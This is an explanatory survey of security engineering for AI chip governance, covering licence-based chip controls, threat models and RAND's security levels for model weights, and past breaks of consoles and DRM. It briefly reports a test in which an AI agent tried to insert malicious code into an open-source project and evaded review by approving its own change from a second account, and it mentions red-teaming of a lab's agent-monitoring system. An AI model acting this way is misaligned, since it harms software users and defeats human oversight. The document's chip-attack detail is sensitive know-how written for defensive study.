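# Security engineering and cryptography for AI verification and hardware governance

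## What does AI hardware governance need from security engineering?

AI hardware governance uses computer chips, and the buildings and networks that house them, to check or control how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Training a leading AI model can take more than a hundred thousand specialised chips, and a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments try to govern AI through chips: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and officials can count the arithmetic operations a chip performs. Algorithms and data are much harder to control because anyone can copy them.

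The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025 that may soon become law, would make exporters secure AI chips with a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits, and gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. Congress is considering the bill for its annual defence package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has signalled support for a slate of chip export bills that lawmakers want in that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

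The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade group, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, recalls that staff of Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips and a member of the association, told him privately that the company could build the tracking mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this on Foster's word alone. Both the association and Nvidia's staff could be right, because feasibility depends on which adversary the mechanism has to defeat.

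Security engineering is the discipline of building systems that keep working while somebody tries to make them fail. It starts with a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what access, money and skill that opponent has. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and hard to forge, supplies many of its tools. Ansari complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote almost all the literature on chip governance, and that they invoke "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them, at what cost or against what threat model. Hardware engineers rarely write about governance. Ansari grades 20 proposed mechanisms from deployable to speculative, and the ones an arms-control treaty for AI would most need are the least mature.

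### Four kinds of work

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Securing them would assure AI developers, and governments that fear misuse, that a powerful model stays under its maker's control. Verifying chip locations would give export officials evidence that a chip is still in the country they approved, and give honest buyers a cheap way to show it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or around a chip that report on, limit or prove its use, would let regulators and treaty partners apply rules without an inspector on site. Verifiable claims about computation would let a developer convince regulators or rivals that a training run stayed below some limit without revealing its weights or data.

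In each case a prover makes a claim about its chips or computation and a verifier checks it, or a defender tries to keep something from a thief. The techniques for these two problems overlap. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that encrypting the traffic between chips could stop a thief from reading weights off the cables and could also limit how many chips an owner can join into one cluster. Their report came out of a workshop that brought together academic hardware-security specialists and policy researchers, which is still uncommon.

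### The shared tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A verifier who keeps a 32-byte hash can therefore check, months later, that a file of a trillion numbers has not changed.

A commitment uses a hash to fix data now for checking later. The prover picks a random number *r*, computes *c* = H(*r*, *m*) for the data *m*, and sends *c* to the verifier. Later the prover reveals *r* and *m*, and the verifier recomputes the hash. The verifier learns nothing about *m* before then, because it cannot test a guess without *r*. The prover cannot swap in other data, because that would require finding a second input with the same hash. A developer could commit to snapshots of its weights during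 training and later reveal only those that an auditor picks.

A key is a number that lets its holder do something that others cannot. In public-key cryptography, the holder generates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public one. To make a digital signature, the holder combines the private key with the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show when they signed, whether the message is true, or whether they obtained the key honestly, and much of what goes wrong in hardware governance results from these limits.

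Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and an owner who could replace the firmware could control what the chip does. To prevent this, manufacturers fix a small piece of start-up code and a key in the chip at the factory. At power-on, this code checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after it. This process is called secure boot. The fixed code and key are called the root of trust because every later check depends on them and nothing checks them.

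Attestation lets a remote verifier check which firmware a device has loaded. The device hashes its firmware as it loads, adds a random number that the verifier has just sent, and signs both with a private key that should never leave the device. The random number, called a nonce, shows that the reply is new and not a copy of an earlier one. If the manufacturer keeps a list of every device's public key, the verifier can also tell a real chip from a program that imitates one.

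A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it loaded. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has one. This TEE does not protect against attackers with physical access to the chip, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

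Physical protection comes in three kinds. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open. O'Gara and colleagues define this as costing more than some, but not all, relevant attackers can pay. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone opened it, so it works only if an inspector checks it. Tamper-responsive hardware erases its secrets or disables itself when someone opens it, as some commercial key-storage modules already do, and it usually needs a power supply even during shipping.

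### A chip that needs a licence

A licensing scheme puts most of these tools to work at once. Researchers at CNAS and at RAND, an American policy research institute, proposed that an AI chip should run only while it holds a current, signed licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version for AI chips:

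1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's device ID, a serial number that nobody can alter. For a chip with no network connection, an email will do.
2. The regulator decides whether this owner may use this chip. If so, it writes a small file containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of work, and signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip. At 1.5 to 2 billion ticks a second, that is about a week.
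3. The chip starts, and secure boot confirms that the firmware is the manufacturer's.
4. The firmware checks that the device ID matches, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature fits the regulator's public key.
5. The firmware records the licence number in permanent memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts until it finds another licence.

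This protocol, the set of rules for who sends what and who checks what, is sound because nobody can write a licence that passes step 4 without the regulator's private key. But the system also includes the silicon, the firmware, the regulator's office and the people in it, and the protocol's guarantee holds only while all of them behave as the rules assume.

The private key that signs licences has to stay secret, because anyone who copies it can license every chip of the design indefinitely. Petrie suggests that several regulators should sign each licence, so that stealing one key is not enough. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) also proposes separate keys for separate batches of chips. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key needs the same protection, since its holder can approve firmware that contains no licence check.

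The issuer must also guard against employees who sign licences for thieves and smugglers who submit false applications, because either can lead to a validly signed licence without anyone stealing the key. Lawful users can be harmed too. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, all licensed chips would eventually stop working permanently.

Nobody must be able to bypass the licence check. Secure boot rejects modified firmware, but it would accept old firmware from before the licensing scheme, because the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid. The usual defence is rollback protection, a counter that stores the lowest firmware version the chip will accept and can only increase. Bugs can still undermine the check. If the manufacturer signs a release with an exploitable flaw, chips that last updated before that release can install it and keep using it indefinitely. An owner might also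 find a kind of work that the check doesn't cover, or stop a failed check from halting the chip.

A chip must reject licences that have already been used and licences issued for other chips. A device ID prevents a licence from working on another chip, as long as nobody can rewrite the ID. Preventing reuse is harder because the owner holds the memory that records used licences. If the owner can restore that memory to an earlier state, a used licence will work again. Signing the record does not help, since the earlier record also had a valid signature. One-way fuses, which a chip can burn and nobody can restore, solve this, but Petrie guesses that a current chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. Weekly licences would burn about 260 over five years. Monthly licences would burn only 60, but a stolen chip could then run for up to a month.

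The later design does not need the record. The chip generates a 128-bit nonce, and a licence is valid only for that nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one at about 10<sup>-25</sup>, even after 36 trillion licences. This estimate covers only the protocol and assumes that the generator is random, but an owner with physical access to the chip can try to bias the generator.

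A licence that expires on a date requires the chip to have a reliable clock, but the owner controls the chip's power and connections and could tamper with it. Licensing a number of clock cycles removes the need for a date, though an owner could interfere with the wires that carry the count. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. Cycle-based licences also don't expire if unused, so owners can stockpile them in case the regulator stops issuing more. To limit this, the regulator can refuse new licences until the chip attests that it has used the old ones.

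Finally, the cryptography has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. Petrie's firmware design keeps the regulator's public key in firmware, so an update can replace it, which could help or harm security. The later design wires the key into the silicon, where nobody can alter it, even to fix a problem. This trade-off has become less theoretical. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though without an immediate and widespread threat. A British official called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). It is not public whether they include the signature schemes in licence designs. Petrie had already recommended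 building several kinds of check into each chip, including some that don't use public-key cryptography.

Some of these failures affect far more chips than others. Interfering with a meter's wires takes skilled work on each chip. A leaked signing key or a firmware flaw is a class break, an attack that can be repeated on every device of the same design with little extra effort. Petrie wants designers to stop the scalable attacks first and admits that physical attacks would defeat the firmware version. That priority seems right against a smuggler with thousands of chips, but it is much less reassuring against a state. In 2024, Petrie thought a proof of concept might take three months and deployment a year. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still classes the enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals.

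### When the opponent owns the device

Most computer security protects a device's owner from somebody else, so the owner wants it to work, installs updates and reports break-ins. In hardware governance, the opponent often owns the device and can take it to a laboratory. As O'Gara and colleagues write, "the users themselves could be attackers". This opponent has no deadline, can buy spare chips to destroy, and can look for weaknesses unobserved. Scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams, the tools for imaging and altering chips, are getting cheaper.

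TEEs, counters and secure memory are all in commercial use, but a good record there counts for less than it seems to, because their designers had other threat models in mind and a governance rule would make these mechanisms far more valuable targets. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) likewise warns that commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The threat model should specify the attacker's resources, since a company dodging a rule is a very different opponent from an intelligence service.

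The pattern does not hold in every case. A developer that guards weights in its own data centre owns the chips, and the thief is an outsider or an employee, but if the same weights run on somebody else's machines, the owner of those machines could be the thief. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* treats the AI model itself as the possible insider, which earlier proposals mostly leave out.

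The owner of a licensed chip can keep it in an unknown place, inside a shielded room, with no network connection, where nobody can reliably send it an "off" signal. Petrie therefore makes stopping the default, so the chip works only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. CNAS notes that this default could also be used to make owners install security patches, since they must keep coming back for licences.

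## Whom must a mechanism withstand?

A licence check that stops a smuggler may do nothing against an intelligence service, so a designer has to settle who the opponent is before choosing a mechanism. Threat modelling is the procedure for settling it. It consists of six questions, and an AI developer that wants to protect its model weights might answer them like this:

1. What is the asset? The weights, a file of perhaps several terabytes that must stay secret. A leak is permanent, because nobody can recall a copied file.
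2. Who is the opponent? A criminal group, a rival company or a foreign intelligence service.
3. What access does the opponent start with? An outsider starts with the public website. An employee may start with a login on the machines that hold the file.
4. What can the opponent spend, in money, people and time?
5. What does success bring? The thief saves the cost of training and gets a model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.
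6. What does getting caught cost? A rival company risks prosecution and its customers. An intelligence officer who never leaves home risks very little.

The mechanism comes after that. Skipping ahead tends to produce a defence against whichever attacker the designer finds easiest to imagine.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the most complete public threat model for weights. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats, and sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they can commit to a single operation.

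| Category | Effort behind one operation | Budget up to | Typical attacker | Independent layers of defence suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | No number given |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers looking for easy targets | No number given |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with less money but real access | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
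| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | 4 |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | 8 |

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the categories. A system at SL3 can probably stop a category 3 attacker. For SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most category 5 operations.

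A single scale is easy to use, but it doesn't rate an attacker's access separately from its budget. RAND grouped the ten-person gang with the disgruntled researcher because defending against either costs about the same, though the defences only partly overlap. The owner of a governed chip fits the scale badly. A company that owns one may have a category 3 budget, yet it holds the device indefinitely, and a category 5 agency attacking a foreign data centre would have to work hard to get that access.

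RAND also listed 38 attack routes in nine groups, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and asked its experts how likely each was to work. Their scores translate into these chances of success:

| Route | Criminal group or insider | State agency, ordinary operation | State agency, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less protected copy | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
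| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Defeating physical hardware protection | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These are rough averages of opinion, and they describe an attack on an ordinary technology company with basic defences. Each figure also covers only one useful step of a theft. A theft that took three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would succeed about a third of the time. Repeated attempts raise the odds. Ten independent attempts at 20% each give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and RAND believes the leading states can mount more than 100 category 4 operations a year.

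The last row matters most for hardware governance. The estimate includes everything the attacker must do first, including getting to the machine, so a chip's owner, who already has the machine, should do better than these figures indicate.

RAND gives reasons to think its experts' estimates were too low. State operations often run for years before anyone notices them, and several national security officials said that most of those they knew about never became public. A record of detected attacks is therefore a biased sample. The experts also agreed much less about states than about criminals. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a category 5 operation.

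The budget column may be going out of date too. Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. There is already some evidence for this. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one test 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet, according to a commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get hidden malicious code into an open-source project and got around independent review by approving its own change from a second account. In 2024 RAND gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of succeeding through outside code that a company builds into its own.

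### When the asset changes

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept RAND's five attackers but asked how to protect a different asset, the techniques that make training more efficient. Such techniques are worth stealing because from 2012 to 2023 they halved the computing power needed for a given language-model result about every eight months.

But a technique can be explained in one conversation. It is recorded in code and documents and known to researchers, and an attacker can learn it by reading a screen or hiring a former employee. The experts in this study rated human intelligence, the recruiting or deceiving of people, as their highest concern. Their main remedy was compartmentalisation, meaning that few people know the whole of anything. At the upper levels this would restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich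 and colleagues expect such measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would, and accept that a company might sensibly aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its ideas.

Weights are easier to guard because they are large, few people need to read them in full, and a company can keep them in a small number of places. RAND's urgent recommendations are therefore to reduce the number of copies and the number of people with access, and to have those people work through narrow software interfaces that make copying hard. Its experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen people, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

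At SL4, designers build protections into dedicated hardware at critical points instead of trusting software and general-purpose hardware. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) while the model runs. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, although it is vulnerable to interposer attacks, in which a device sits between the processor and its memory. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except in production use.

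### Why outgoing bandwidth matters

Because the file is large, defenders can also slow its theft by limiting bandwidth, even if they don't know how the thief got in. Sending *S* bytes over a link that carries *B* bits a second takes 8*S*/*B* seconds. One terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 megabits a second. It takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about three months at 1 megabit a second.

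A cap therefore gives the defender time, but it prevents theft only if somebody sees the alarm and can cut the connection within the 22 hours. The cap also has to hold when the attacker controls the computers behind it, which is why RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4.

RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some called it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. A rough calculation suggests why they disagreed. Suppose a data centre writes a million tokens (word fragments of about four bytes each) per second. Its genuine output is then 32 megabits per second, so a tight cap on outgoing data would barely affect its customers. But a thief who could disguise a terabyte as an equal volume of genuine answers would finish in under three days. Busier services need looser caps, and a service that sends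 images or video needs a much looser one.

Thieves can also shrink the file by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the transfer time by three quarters but somewhat lowers the model's quality. A transfer cap at one building doesn't stop an attacker from stealing a second copy kept elsewhere, carrying the weights out on a disk, or distilling the model, which means training an imitation on its answers.

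### What the laboratories say they meet

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, documents that twelve companies' published safety policies include a section on weight security. Anthropic has published unusual detail about its own. Its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards include limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve sensitive access. Anthropic says these safeguards protect weights against non-state attackers. In May 2025 it narrowed that claim to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Before then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

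Anthropic's level 3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers. RAND's category 3 includes insiders, and RAND gives a senior member of the research team as an example.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves state attackers with chains of undiscovered software flaws out of scope, and the company says no frontier developer can currently withstand them. The report lists ten controls, including the bandwidth limits, hourly renewal of privileged logins and a list of permitted programs. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Withholding such details is reasonable because they would help thieves, but it prevents outsiders from judging how strong the controls are.

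Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once AI can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone. Its previous policy included a commitment to pause if the company could not put required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic changed the policy because it believes a careful developer who stops while others continue only falls behind. That may well be true, but a thief can still steal from the least protected laboratory, whatever example another company sets.

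Outside estimates are also lower than SL4. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force guessed in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, puts them at roughly SL3. An outside report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that neither the laboratories nor existing data centres could stop a state from stealing weights. None of these is an audit against RAND's levels. In early 2026, a METR staff member carried out something closer to a real test, spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and finding several new vulnerabilities, but that system is only one of many layers of security.

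Attackers can succeed by ordinary means. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a platform and obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The company closed the route within hours, and the contractors never reached the weights. A bandwidth cap would not have stopped them, because they wanted to use the model and did not need to copy it.

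### Work towards level 5

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators can build SL5 facilities today with proven technology. These conclusions are compatible because the 2024 judgement was mainly about systems connected to the internet, while the 2026 design covers buildings that only run finished models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins them with data diodes (links that physically carry data in one direction only) and uses mathematical proof to check the critical components. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency services. A commercial laboratory that changes its software every day and lets hundreds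 of researchers experiment on its newest model could not work in such a building.

Others are trying to turn SL5 into guidance that builders can follow. The SL5 Task Force brings together more than 50 participants, including laboratory decision-makers, chip suppliers and national security leaders, to write a roadmap and a standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, analyses threats and gaps in today's AI data centres. At a July workshop held by NIST (2026), one speaker presented the task force's SL5 work and another a RAND standard for SL3. RAND had written in 2024 that its levels were not meant to serve as a standard, but companies and officials evidently needed one.

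### The price of a break

A thief has to steal a model's weights only once, so they can compare the cost of a single operation with the model's full value. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4. If getting caught had no consequences, a $10 million operation to steal a model worth that much would be profitable on average with any chance of success above about 13%.

An opponent attacking chips usually has to defeat many of them, so the useful figure is the average cost per chip, *F*/*N* + *m*, where *F* is the one-off cost of finding the attack, *N* is the number of chips and *m* is the cost of repeating the attack on each one. In an invented example, a chip sells for $30,000. A software attack on it costs $1 million to find and $100 per chip to apply, while a laboratory attack costs $500,000 to develop and $5,000 per chip in skilled work.

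| Chips | Software break, per chip | Laboratory break, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,100 | $55,000 |
| 100 | $10,100 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,100 | $5,500 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $5,050 |

For a smuggler with 10,000 chips, the software protection is about 25 times weaker, even though the first successful break costs twice as much. Breaking it adds less than 1% to the price of each chip, while the laboratory break adds about 17%. The software break is the class break, as its *m* shows.

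Whether 17% is enough to deter a smuggler depends on the gain. If buyers in a forbidden country pay $10,000 above the legal price, the cost of the laboratory break only halves the smuggler's profit. If they pay $4,000 extra, the laboratory break loses money at any volume, while the software break is profitable from about 260 chips. A one-in-five risk of a $200 million penalty, spread over 10,000 chips, adds an expected cost of $4,000 per chip. At the $10,000 premium, this leaves the smuggler who uses the laboratory break with $950 per chip. Modest hardware protection and competent investigators can together remove nearly all of the profit, which neither does alone.

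Nearly every term changes if the attacker is a state. It may already have the attack, in which case *F* is already paid and the software break costs $100 even for the first chip. RAND stresses that one more operation costs an agency far less than developing the capability from nothing. RAND also counts legal cover among state resources, which lowers the expected penalty. And a state that wants chips for a military programme may pay a price at which no smuggler could make a profit.

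### From threat to mechanism

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, argued in 2024 that reasoning about hardware mechanisms should start with the threat, then identify the assurance needed against it, and only then choose a mechanism. An assurance is a claim somebody can rely on against a named opponent, such as that no commercial reseller can move 1,000 chips abroad without officials finding out within a month. Once the assurance is defined, inspections, sales records or a contract may turn out to support it more cheaply than new chip hardware.

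O'Gara and colleagues saw two uses for encrypting the traffic between chips. One is protecting model weights from theft, which requires that an intruder with brief access to the building learn nothing from the traffic. The chips' owner wants this too, and will guard the building and replace faulty parts, so ordinary encryption with well-kept keys probably suffices.

A mechanism that limits the size of a cluster must withstand the chips' owner. Its security depends on whether the chip can hide a key from the owner, and on whether one extracted key unlocks a single chip or the entire product line. The strength of the encryption hardly matters. The owner might also get around the limit without attacking the encryption, by training more slowly across several permitted clusters.

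A mechanism can be adequate against one threat and nearly worthless against another, and calling it "encryption" obscures the difference. O'Gara and colleagues treat the choice of opponent as an open challenge, writing that protection against tampering may have to withstand attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors". On RAND's scale, a state's top-priority operation has a thousand times the budget of a criminal syndicate's. Nobody can estimate a mechanism's cost or lead time without knowing which of the two it must withstand.

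Heim's order is still too strict as a rule for research. Chips take years to design, and engineers who waited for governments to agree on a threat would start too late. Looking at the mechanism first also lets one notice that it has two uses. The order matters much more when someone proposes to make a mechanism compulsory. The Chip Security Act would accept mechanisms that stop very different smugglers. An owner who can alter the software may defeat a software check at no cost per chip, but can pass an audit only if the auditor finds the chips in the room.

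There is a case for starting with goals and the losses an owner cannot accept, before considering threats. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) builds its strategy for an AI data centre this way, and classes threat-first thinking as tactics. This approach suits a state opponent, whose methods the defender can't list in advance. The bandwidth cap, for example, slows a thief even if they use a route that none of RAND's 32 experts thought of.

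## How long have on-chip controls lasted against their owners?

Pay-television companies, film studios and games console makers have spent decades selling devices that restrict what their buyers can do. Their experience is the closest track record we have for governed AI chips, because an attacker has the device at home and can work on it for as long as they like. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, said in a talk that "tamper-resistance is used precisely where there is mutual mistrust".

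The times below run from a device's first sale until somebody publicly showed that an owner could defeat the control. Some controls failed earlier than listed, because private breaks have no known date.

| Control | Time it held | Main kind of failure | What the first break took | Did it spread to every unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-TV smart cards, early 1990s | Varied by card | Design error, later physical attack | Adhesive tape; later, rented laboratory time | Yes, until the broadcaster replaced the cards |
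| Dallas DS5002FP security chip | Fell by 1996 | Design error | About $300 of parts, under three months | The method did; each chip had its own key |
| DVD encryption (1996) | 3 years | Design error, leaked key | A home computer | Yes |
| Blu-ray encryption (2006) | Under a year | Leaked keys | A home computer | To discs already on sale |
| First Xbox (2001) | 6 months | Design error | A $33 circuit board, a chip costing about $50, a doctoral student | Yes |
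| Xbox 360 (2005) | Nearly 6 years | Physical attack | A cheap add-on chip | Console by console |
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | 4 years | Implementation error that exposed a key | A few expert volunteers | Yes |
| Infineon security chip | Several years | Physical attack | About six months in a laboratory | No |
| Xbox One (2013) | 12 years | Physical attack | Custom equipment, millions of restarts | Original model only, console by console |
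| Nintendo Switch (2017) | 13 months | Implementation error | A USB cable and a scrap of metal | Yes, to all units sold until then |
| PlayStation 5 (2020) | Nearly 6 years | Implementation error | Two software flaws | To consoles without the latest updates |
| Nvidia's mining limiter (2021) | Under 3 weeks | Vendor mistake | Downloading a driver | Yes, for the first card that had it |
| Nintendo Switch 2 (2025) | 16 months | Implementation error | A $25 program, two consoles, an AI coding tool | For about three weeks, until an update |

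Half of the ten controls with a measurable life failed within 16 months, and only the Xbox One's lasted more than six years. A designer of AI chips can learn more from how the controls failed than from how long they lasted, since some failures were avoidable and others probably weren't.

### Flaws in the design

Early pay-TV decoders took smart cards, plastic cards that contain a small computer. The cards left the factory with every channel switched on, and the broadcaster sent signals over the air to switch off whatever a subscriber had not paid for. A card could record such a signal only if the decoder supplied a higher voltage through one contact. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* (1996) describes how subscribers covered that contact with tape, cancelled their subscriptions and went on watching. An "off" signal to an AI chip has the same weakness, because it also has to pass through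 equipment that the customer controls. This is why Petrie's licence makes the chip stop by default.

Card makers began generating the voltage inside the chip, and attackers turned to microscopes and lasers. Some pirates used focused ion beam machines, which cost several million dollars but could be rented by the hour from semiconductor companies. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV* shows pirate devices for two cards from BSkyB, the British satellite broadcaster. One blocked deactivation, and another replaced the card's processor with a Dallas DS5002FP, a commercial security chip.

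A European signals agency had described the Dallas chip's product line as the most secure processors on general sale. Each chip had encrypted memory, its own secret key, and a pin that erased the key when an alarm went off. Kuhn broke the chip in a student laboratory without touching its physical protection, using an attack that neither its designers nor its evaluators had thought of. The chip encrypted its data one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so he could use a personal computer to try them all and observe how the chip behaved.

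DVD encryption used 40-bit keys, about the longest that American export rules then allowed for mass-market products. A computer testing a million keys a second would exhaust all 2<sup>40</sup> (1.1 trillion) in 13 days, and flaws in the cipher made the search much shorter. In 1999 hobbyists released a program that unlocked the discs, helped by a key that one maker of player software had protected badly. Blu-ray's designers used 128-bit keys and, in case keys leaked, let the licensing body block a compromised player from playing future discs. Hobbyists were soon reading keys out of the memory of player software on ordinary PCs. The licensing body withdrew those keys and the hobbyists found others, but each leaked key opened only discs made before it was withdrawn.

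The first Xbox had a 512-byte start-up program and a secret key hidden in one of its support chips. At power-on, the program travelled unencrypted to the processor over a very fast connection. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) reports that a former Microsoft employee confirmed the developers thought nobody could intercept it. Commercial equipment for doing so cost more than $25,000. Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, built his own, and his paper *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) lists the board at $33. Every Xbox contained the same key, so recovering it from one console was a class break, meaning that it compromised them all.

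Microsoft threw away thousands of finished Xbox chips and shipped new ones with a new key and an extra check. Two weeks after the new machines appeared, volunteers who wanted to run Linux on the console extracted the new program. The extra check used an algorithm that a standard textbook warned against using in that way. Microsoft knew about the remaining holes but did not pay to replace the chips again. Steil reckons a second replacement would have made the usual hardware modifications virtually impossible.

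### Errors in the code, and the keys they exposed

A sound design can still be implemented badly. The first Xbox's start-up code decrypted the next program and checked only its last four bytes. This would have worked with a cipher in which one altered byte scrambles everything after it. Microsoft apparently used such a cipher in an early version, then switched to RC4, which decrypts each byte independently, so the check missed changes to the rest of the program. The console also began as an AMD design and moved to an Intel processor, which did not halt at an error where an AMD processor would have. Attackers used this difference to run their own code.

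Sony's mistake on the PlayStation 3 concerned digital signatures. Its scheme needs a new random number *k* for each signature. The signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, with

*s* = (*z* + *r* · *d*) / *k*

where *z* comes from the hash of the software, *d* is Sony's private key, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime. An outsider knows *r*, *s* and *z* but not *d* or *k*. Each new signature supplies one more equation and, if *k* is new, one more unknown, so the outsider can never solve for *d*. Sony used the same *k* every time. Two signatures then gave two equations in the same two unknowns, and school algebra did the rest.

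In December 2010, the group fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused a number, *k*, that should be different for every signature, which let outsiders calculate the private key it used to sign PlayStation 3 software. Anyone could then sign software that the console accepted as Sony's, and Sony could not change the keys fixed in the hardware it had already sold. A regulator signing millions of chip licences with the same scheme would need a different *k* for each one, though standard methods now derive *k* from the message and the private key, so it no longer has to be generated at random.

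The Nintendo Switch is a more relevant case for AI chips because Nvidia supplied its main processor. The start-up code had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB without properly checking its length. In April 2018 researchers showed that an owner could use this flaw to run any program before the console's security checks began. The code was permanently built into the silicon, so Nvidia could correct later chips but could not repair consoles already sold. The episode is still a standard comparison for serious security breaks, and Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, used it to warn what Sony might face.

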